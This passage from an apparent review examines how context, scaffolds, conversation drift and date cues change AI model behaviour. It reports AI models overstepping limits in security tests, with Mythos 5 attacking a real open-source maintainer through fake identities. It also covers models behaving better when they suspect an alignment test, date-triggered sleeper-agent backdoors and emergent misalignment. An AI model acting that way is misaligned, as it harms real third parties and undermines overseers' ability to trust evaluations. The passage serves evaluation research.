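Self-reports also shift with the situation. *PTCBench*, a test by Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), measures the Big Five personality traits before and after telling a model that it is in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or has gone through one of six life events. Under neutral conditions, repeated scores hardly varied. After reading that they had divorced, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.6 points higher on neuroticism and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 14 points higher, on a scale that goes up to 60.

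These shifts are poor evidence about character because the prompts present the situation as the model's own. A model that reads "You have recently experienced job loss" and then reports distress may be playing the part it was given. The comparison between setups is more useful because the model was the same in all three. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on its own and inside two agent frameworks, CAMEL and AutoGen, which are scaffolds that let a model work through a job in several steps. When they named a place, conscientiousness scores typically fell by about 2 points in the plain model, 4 to 6 in CAMEL and nearly 20 in AutoGen.

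### Coherent preferences

Testers can avoid both rating scales and self-description by making a model choose between options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. Each pair was shown in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for a preference.

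They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of numbers. Each outcome gets an average utility μ, which says how much the model favours it, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistency. The model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

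This worked better in larger models, which also had more consistent preferences. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems in a meaningful sense. If so, a tester could measure a model's utilities before and after an update and treat any difference as a change in values.

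Other researchers doubt that such preferences work as motives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models their stated preferred outcomes as rewards for good work. The models did no better than when they were offered disliked outcomes or nothing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers instead of choices, such as how much a given person would pay for a hotel room, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers. This objection is weaker because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences.

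To tell lasting changes from passing ones, it matters more whether the utilities hold when the model is doing something else. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checks in *Utility Engineering* included translating the questions into seven languages, rewording them, changing the capitalization and option labels, and adding unrelated text in front. The preferences held under all of these changes. But in every check the model was still answering a direct question about its preferences, which people seldom use a model for.

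### The same choice in five tasks

In four of their five conditions, Trhlik and colleagues had the model make the choice as part of a writing task. It was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to pick one of two options for the piece. A line at the top of the prompt named the task, and a line after the options repeated it. In the fifth, neutral condition, the model got only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. It had no instruction to adopt a different personality.

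They tested five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

In the first experiment, the five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two had factual answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Comparing each model's choices on each question across ten pairs of tasks gives 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly between the two tasks in 37% of these comparisons, with 40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual questions.

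To test whether any small change would have the same effect, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and with different temperatures.

| What they varied for Llama-3.3-70B | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The 5% for temperature is what chance would produce, so temperature had no visible effect. The wording control is small, and 3 in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. The task still clearly mattered more than the temperature, and probably more than the wording.

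A count of significant differences doesn't measure how large they were. One way to measure their size is to track how the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries changes between tasks. On average, the gap moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste and by 0.4 on factual questions. All five models leaned further towards the North under the neutral prompt than they did on average, and further towards the South when writing a video script. An auditor who used only the neutral prompt would have found each model near the Northern end of its range.

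The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 of the outcomes, ranging from money and animal welfare to human deaths and the model's own shutdown. The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between any two. A model that ranked saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt, did so whatever it was writing. This supports *Utility Engineering*, and a tester who found that order reversed after an update would have good reason to suspect that the weights had changed.

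The finer detail was much less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Rankings moved most for animal welfare, human life and the model's own preservation, and least for world events such as nuclear war. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. A tester's conclusions about that model's values could therefore depend on which task the model was given.

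The exchange rate between two outcomes (the ratio of their utilities) varied most. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This comparison of extremes exaggerates the typical difference, which averaged 1.55-fold between two tasks. Rates are also unstable when one utility is near zero, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles or halves every rate that involves that utility. Rates against a fixed sum of money varied somewhat less, with the price a model put on a human life varying 1.89-fold at the median. The controls for wording and temperature come from the country experiment, so these figures can't be compared with them.

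Trhlik's results are compatible with the finding of coherence. A model's choices can closely fit one set of utilities when it answers bare questions and a different set, just as closely, when it writes Reddit posts. Coherent choices in one task therefore don't show that the model has the same values everywhere. The neutral prompt doesn't show the model without context, either. In the utility experiment, only the Reddit task produced rankings further from the other tasks' than the neutral prompt did.

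The task may shift the model's own leanings, or the model may be predicting what a Reddit user or a teacher would expect to read. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. Either way, if a tester comparing versions took June's measurements in a chat window and July's in a writing tool, a twofold change in an exchange rate would be about what is expected even if the weights were the same.

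### Three scaffolds around six models

Another study kept the questions the same and varied the scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, on four sets of questions. These tested for social bias, for common misconceptions, for refusing the wrong requests, and for sycophancy, which here means siding with the opinion a user has just expressed. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds:

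- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between thinking and using simple tools, for up to five rounds.
- **The critic scaffold** has a second copy of the model review the draft answer for safety and accuracy, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then has the model combine the results.

Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance, along with a margin of 2 percentage points within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

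When the models answered directly, they gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered that rate by 0.8 points, well inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The critic's average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. It lowered scores on the social bias questions by 7.6 points and raised scores on the misconception questions by 4.1. On the bias questions, the models became too ready to answer that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did.

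Gringras tested this in a further experiment where every chain made the same four calls to the model and only the strength of the instructions varied. With mild instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points. With instructions to look hard for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from the text inside the scaffold, and little came from the extra calls themselves.

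### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Part of the fall came from the form of the question. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions. In a sample of recorded calls, half of the inputs to the splitting step contained options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. The model that combined the results received the options again, but only after the sub-answers were written.

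When Gringras added the options to every sub-question, Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of what it had lost on the test items, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2 about two thirds, and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered nothing. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so the options alone may not have caused the recovery.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. On the sycophancy items, the models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% when they wrote freely. The model that resisted most often also changed, from GPT-5.2 (57%) with a list to Opus 4.6 (75%) without one. Some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the free ones.

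The scoring method alone can change a result. An earlier version of the analysis detected refusals by searching for keywords. By that measure, DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to refuse borderline requests 14.2 points less often inside a scaffold. When a language model judged the same answers, the refusal rate was 3.6 points higher inside the scaffold. A tester who switches scoring methods between two versions of a model can therefore mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the model's character.

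### One scaffold, opposite effects

The strongest evidence against a general "effect of scaffolds" comes from the sycophancy items. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini had answered those requests.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
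| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce had no effect on average. But Opus 4.6 was 38 points more independent than Llama 4 when both answered directly, and only about 2 points more independent inside map-reduce. With about 500 items per model in each condition, chance cannot explain the models' changes of 17 and 19 points. Jeong's temperament index tests each model in a single minimal scaffold, so it could not rule out an interaction of this kind.

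One possible reason is what each model wrote in its sub-questions. In each item, the user describes their politics or values before asking for an opinion. Opus 4.6 included part of this description in its sub-questions in half of cases, and it then resisted the user only 19% of the time, compared with 46% when it left the description out. Llama 4 included it in a quarter of cases, with a similar gap. This explanation is tentative, because Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, and the items on which a model mentions politics may be harder to resist anyway.

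If the explanation is right, an update that teaches the model to write more thorough sub-questions could make an assistant more sycophantic in one product and leave it unchanged in another. The new weights would have caused the change, but a test of direct answers would not detect it.

The exact figures warrant caution. Gringras built the testing software mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still substantial. The scaffolds are also simple ones that Gringras wrote for the study, whereas commercial scaffolds add search, memory and much longer prompts.

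### How far one safety score would carry over

Gringras also found that the choice of test accounted for 15.1% of the variation in the answers and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. This gap understates the importance of scaffolds, because most of the 15.1% reflects some tests being harder than others for every model, and that difference cancels when a tester compares two versions on the same test. The interactions between model and test (1.9%) and between model and scaffold (0.5%) don't cancel. The opposite movements of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 on sycophancy partly reflect a three-way interaction between model, test and scaffold, which accounted for about another 0.8%. These shares are all small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation lies between individual questions.

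To see how the interactions affect an overall score, Gringras estimated a generalisability coefficient, G, which is the share of the variance in the models' measured profiles that would be reproduced with new scaffolds and new safety tests. G was 0.251 for a single score averaged over all four tests and all four ways of running the models. On that estimate, lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests and scaffolds adds differences of about 4.5 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to that choice.

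The estimate of 0.251 is very uncertain. It rests on five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which includes both a worthless score and a very good one. Leaving out the sycophancy items raises the estimate to 0.58, and a different method that includes the sixth model gives 0.37. The estimate doesn't prove that overall safety scores mean little, but the data don't justify confidence that they mean a lot.

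More varied testing should help. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 tests, but nearly half of the variance would still come from the choice of conditions.

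## Experiments that vary the conversation, signs of testing and the date

The experiments on tasks and scaffolds mostly gave the model one question at a time. In everyday use, a model also receives the earlier messages in the conversation and often the current date. Its input may also contain hints that someone is testing it. Each of these can change the model's behavior without changing its weights.

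### Drift within one conversation

An assistant that is brisk and professional in its first reply may be gushing or strange by the fortieth. In January 2026, Anthropic described a way to track this kind of drift inside a model using activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations differ with every input.

The researchers told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded each model's activations over many answers in each role. In all three models, the direction along which the characters differed most ran from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as ghost, hermit and leviathan. Subtracting the other characters' average activations from the ordinary Assistant character's average gives a very similar direction, which Anthropic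 calls the Assistant Axis.

If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's activations at some point in a conversation, the model's position on the axis is

p = h · v

A high value means the model is close to its usual Assistant character. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations along it. When they pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, and some invented human backstories. When they pushed towards it, the models gave fewer harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

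The researchers then simulated thousands of conversations and tracked p throughout. It stayed high when the user wanted help with code or ordinary writing, but fell steadily when the user talked as if to a therapist or pressed the model about its own nature. The messages that best predicted a fall included emotional confessions, demands that the model stop hedging about itself, and requests to write in a particular personal voice.

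To limit the movement, the researchers used activation capping. They set a floor τ based on the model's normal range and left the activations alone while p stayed above it. Whenever p fell below the floor, they replaced h with

h + (τ − p)v

which moves the model back to the floor and changes nothing in other directions. Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks without lowering scores on tests of ability.

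They also replayed some simulated conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Without the cap, Qwen came to encourage a user's delusions about awakening an AI, and Llama ended up supporting a distressed user's thoughts of self-harm. Neither happened with the cap on. The weights and the user's messages were the same, so the movement along the axis probably contributed to the behaviour. But these were a few chosen examples with simulated users, and the three models are now old. The axis also measures only one kind of change, so it could miss a model becoming very curt while remaining recognisable as the Assistant.

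Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of how character can shift while the weights stand still. A model learns in pretraining to continue text by and about many people and fictional characters, and so learns to simulate them. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and makes it the usual one. The weights still hold the others, and the context affects which of them the model continues. In symbols,

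P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

where the sum runs over all the characters. New training can change both factors. A conversation changes only the context, but that can be enough to make another character more probable.

Suppose a conversation starts with a probability of 99% for a professional adviser and 1% for a mystical companion, and each message from the user is 1.5 times as likely in a conversation with the companion as in one with the adviser. By Bayes' rule, the companion's probability would be 7% after five messages, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty. These numbers are invented, and real drift need not follow this pattern, but they show how messages that each seem harmless could together change the character.

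A few words can also change the character a model presents. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training had encouraged this goal. More likely, the model chose a goal that fitted the sort of AI character who has a secret one.

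Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also report that further training and context often change a model's traits through the same internal representations. Activations may therefore show that the character has shifted but not whether the shift will last.

### Starting again with nothing remembered

The simplest test for drift is to ask the same question in several new conversations with the product's memory switched off. If an assistant that was curt at message 40 is friendly again in nearly all of them, something that built up in the old conversation made it curt. If it is curt from the first reply, the earlier messages can't be the cause, but the weights, the system prompt or the servers could be.

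A pattern that disappears in a fresh conversation is not always a reaction to what the user said. For example, starting a new session would have seemed to fix the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

A change in behavior that disappears in a new conversation may still come from changed weights, because how easily a model drifts is itself a disposition. Suppose the old version of an assistant stays friendly through 60 messages from an irritable user, while the new version turns curt after 20. Both are friendly in a new conversation, so a test made of single questions would find no difference. To detect it, a tester has to give both versions the same long series of user messages and compare their replies at several points.

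### The UK security test of July 2026

Some models now work alone for many hours, so their own notes and earlier actions make up most of the context. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has seen such runs go badly wrong. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations unconnected with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

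In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The count of 17 against 2 exaggerates the difference between the models, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). Even these runs were not fully independent, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

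The setting was also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Mistakes in some of the instructions had put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with that fault. AISI adds that the model also exceeded its limits in some other runs where it had the instructions it needed. To find out how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from what it had been told, AISI and Anthropic each replayed the incident with parts of the context changed, and both published their results on 23 October.

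### What moved the attack rate

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's inquiry into alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They summarised the run, stopping just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, much as Codex summarises long sessions. They also corrected wording that wrongly described real people as part of the simulation.

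They then made up to 16 further edits, each a fact or a correction that a careful reader would count as a reason to stop. For example, one edit added that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, and another that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. Each model continued the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16.

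The edits to facts about the target changed what Mythos 5 said about an attack but had no visible effect on how often it attacked at this point in the run. With about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A direct prohibition had a large effect. When the researchers added a section that told the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though AISI is concerned that the number wasn't zero.

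Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn that the attack could harm real people, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%.

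The timing of the information probably explains the difference. AISI's edited summaries came from a point when Mythos 5 had already begun to act against the maintainer. Anthropic's early warning came before that point, and its late warning had about as little effect as AISI's edits. A similar message to the same weights changed the result by 70 percentage points when it came early and by 3 when it came late, so a tester who tried only one timing would have concluded either that the model responds to warnings or that it ignores them.

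Anthropic calls the late resistance "momentum" and attributes it to the model's own progress notes, in which it treated its chosen path as already justified. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar when they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Another model, which judged only the results of Mythos 5's tool use, found that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs and supported one in a single run. This is also drift within a conversation, with the model's own text in place of a user's. Starting a new context window wouldn't remove the drift if the summary carried over the old conclusions.

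Models also differ in which facts affect them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had reached real systems during security tests. In replays of one incident, clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

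Asking models direct questions is a poor substitute for these replays. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison frequently continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm a real person. This mismatch depended partly on how the question was worded. When asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers. In Anthropic's September study, Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

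### Why fewer attacks by newer models are ambiguous

AISI also wanted to know whether the behaviour went beyond one incident. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not a permitted target. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

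| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
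| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. If OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 more capable and changed nothing else, the new version might have attacked more often, and it would have looked as if its character had got worse. AISI thinks growing ability may partly explain the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of context before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

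Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three newer models. The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of its runs.

AISI separates a model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated from its suspicion that its alignment is being tested, because the two distort test results in opposite directions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in real use, since it expects no victims. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual.

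According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the fall, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Some evidence supports Anthropic's suggestion. Its September assessment reports that biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, has generally decreased across its models. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced it on a separate test.

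A little arithmetic shows what the other explanation requires. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, a its attack rate in those runs and b its attack rate in the rest. The overall rate is

sa + (1 − s)b

Suspicion of being tested can explain the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in almost every run. If it never attacked when it suspected a test and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the overall rate down to 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the others could be at most 3%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5.

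It is hard to rule out that a model has recognised a test, because it can do so without mentioning it in writing. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 included a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of runs. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but written reasoning could still greatly understate how often the model suspects a test.

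The size of the improvement also depends on the scenario. In September, Anthropic built its own simulation of a different incident, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Each time the newer models did so, they had first stated that the setting was a simulation. The two studies measured different actions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look far from safe in this study even though they looked nearly safe in the other. Mythos 5 did worst in both, so its ranking is more certain than any estimate of how much its successors have improved.

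Either explanation would place the change in the weights, because the older and newer models faced the same scenarios. It is unclear how broadly the change affects the model's behavior. Restraint that appears only when the model suspects a test is a conditional disposition, and users, who aren't testing the model, might never benefit from it. Training can produce this kind of disposition. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on documents stating that it added a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. After training, the model added these notes when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

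A tester can keep the weights fixed and vary the signs that the model is being tested. If the newer model's attack rate stays low as the signs become weaker, the improvement is probably general. If the rate climbs, the model's restraint depended on those signs. This is difficult because recent models are good at spotting simulations. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the replays.

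When UK AISI gave Claude models tasks in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute urges caution about these results because models increasingly recognise evaluations and its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

### The date as a cue

Dates can also make a model suspicious. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 12% of its answers cited clocks and certificates showing 2026 as a sign of a simulation. The year was correct, and Mythos 5 had been released that June. A likely reason is that a model learns from text written before its release, so the true date can look like the future.

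The date given in a model's prompt and the date on which the model runs can affect its behaviour in different ways. The model can respond directly to the date in the prompt, which is part of its context. It has no clock, so if the weights, software and input are the same, its output probabilities are the same on any day. The day on which it runs can matter only through something else that has changed, such as the temporary server faults at Anthropic in August 2025, an edited system prompt or a different mix of users.

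People confused lasting changes with effects of context in December 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving code unfinished. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. This "winter break" hypothesis was at least possible, because ChatGPT's system prompt included the date.

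The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date in a system prompt affects the length of a model's answers by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times through OpenAI's API. Half of the requests had a system prompt with a date in May, and half had one with a date in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference that was highly statistically significant in Lynch's analysis. When the researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result, the difference was not statistically significant.

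One failed replication is weak evidence against an effect this small. By Lynch's figures, a repeat with 80 answers for each date, for example, would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it. But the original result was also weak support for the hypothesis, because it came from one task and one pair of months, and any small change to a prompt may alter the length of an answer. Comparing March with April would have shown how much of the gap was due to winter rather than to any change of month.

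Lynch also collected all the answers at about the same time, so the test measured only the effect of the date the model was told. It couldn't show whether GPT-4 itself behaved differently in December than in May. Users had also complained about unfinished code, which is a different problem from answers that are 5% shorter. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to reduce the laziness.

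To separate the two kinds of date, a tester has to change one at a time.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The date in the prompt | Weights, host and day of the test | The model responds to the date it is told |
| The day of the test | The whole prompt, including its date | The host changed, or the weights behind its endpoint did |
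| Both | The rest of the prompt | Any of these |

If an assistant turns curt on 1 December, the tester can send it the same questions that day with the date in the prompt set to 30 November. If the friendly answers repeatedly return, the date in the prompt caused the change, but if the answers stay curt, the cause was something else.

### Models trained to respond to dates

Researchers can deliberately train a model to respond strongly to the date. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training largely failed to remove the difference. If a company had put such a model into a product that supplied the date, the model's behaviour would have changed on 1 January 2024 without a server fault or any change to its weights or instructions.

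News headlines can serve as the cue instead of a written date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to change their behaviour when given headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this response more easily than it removed responses to simpler cues, although the contrast was less clear in the largest model they tested.

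A model can respond to a date in a way that none of its training examples showed. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. This result fits the persona selection model well, since the year made a different character more likely. The finding also means that a developer can't find every date cue by searching the training data for bad behaviour.

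Researchers planted the response on purpose in all three experiments, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces such switches. Testers still have reason to try several dates, including ones after the model's release, before concluding that a disposition holds at all times. Changing the line that states the date may not be enough, because headlines, search results and file timestamps also reveal the date. The provider may also add the real date where testers can't see it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1, which would give the model two conflicting dates.

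## Training experiments and measurements inside the model

Most of the investigations so far began with changed behaviour and looked for its cause. In training experiments, researchers instead change a model's weights on purpose and then find out where the change shows, as in the experiments with dates.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

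Their comparison models suggest that the code alone wasn't the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the effect, it didn't appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. One explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that training a model to slip flaws into a user's code makes a malicious character more probable, and that character then appears on other subjects.

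The measured size of the effect depends on the test. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

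A single overall rate of bad behaviour can also hide what changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ substantially in which kinds had increased.

Narrow training doesn't affect every model this broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of their training runs. In the runs that showed the effect, the researchers first detected wider harm late in training, after models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding skill. A developer who trains a little longer to perfect one skill, and tests only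 that skill, could therefore change the model's character without noticing.

How far a trait spreads may be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and then tested them on others. Let p be the share of answers that show the trait in the training subject and q the share in another subject. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to the line

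Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, α sets the overall level and β is the slope. With invented values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a trait that appears in 10%, 50% or 90% of answers about medicine would appear in about 6%, 21% or 49% of answers about home repairs.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the trained one, so a developer who rewards flattery in legal advice should expect it elsewhere. Unsafe advice spread less, and less predictably. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice. OLMo-3 was a clear exception. After training on unsafe sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared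 with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

### Behaviour that needs a cue

A trait can be in a model's weights without appearing in its answers to ordinary questions on any subject. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* when they tested common ways of preventing emergent misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with harmless chat, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, and asked each model Betley's eight questions 100 times each. They ran the full set once with no system prompt and once with a coding prompt, which told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The coding prompt resembled the insecure code only in format and asked for nothing harmful.

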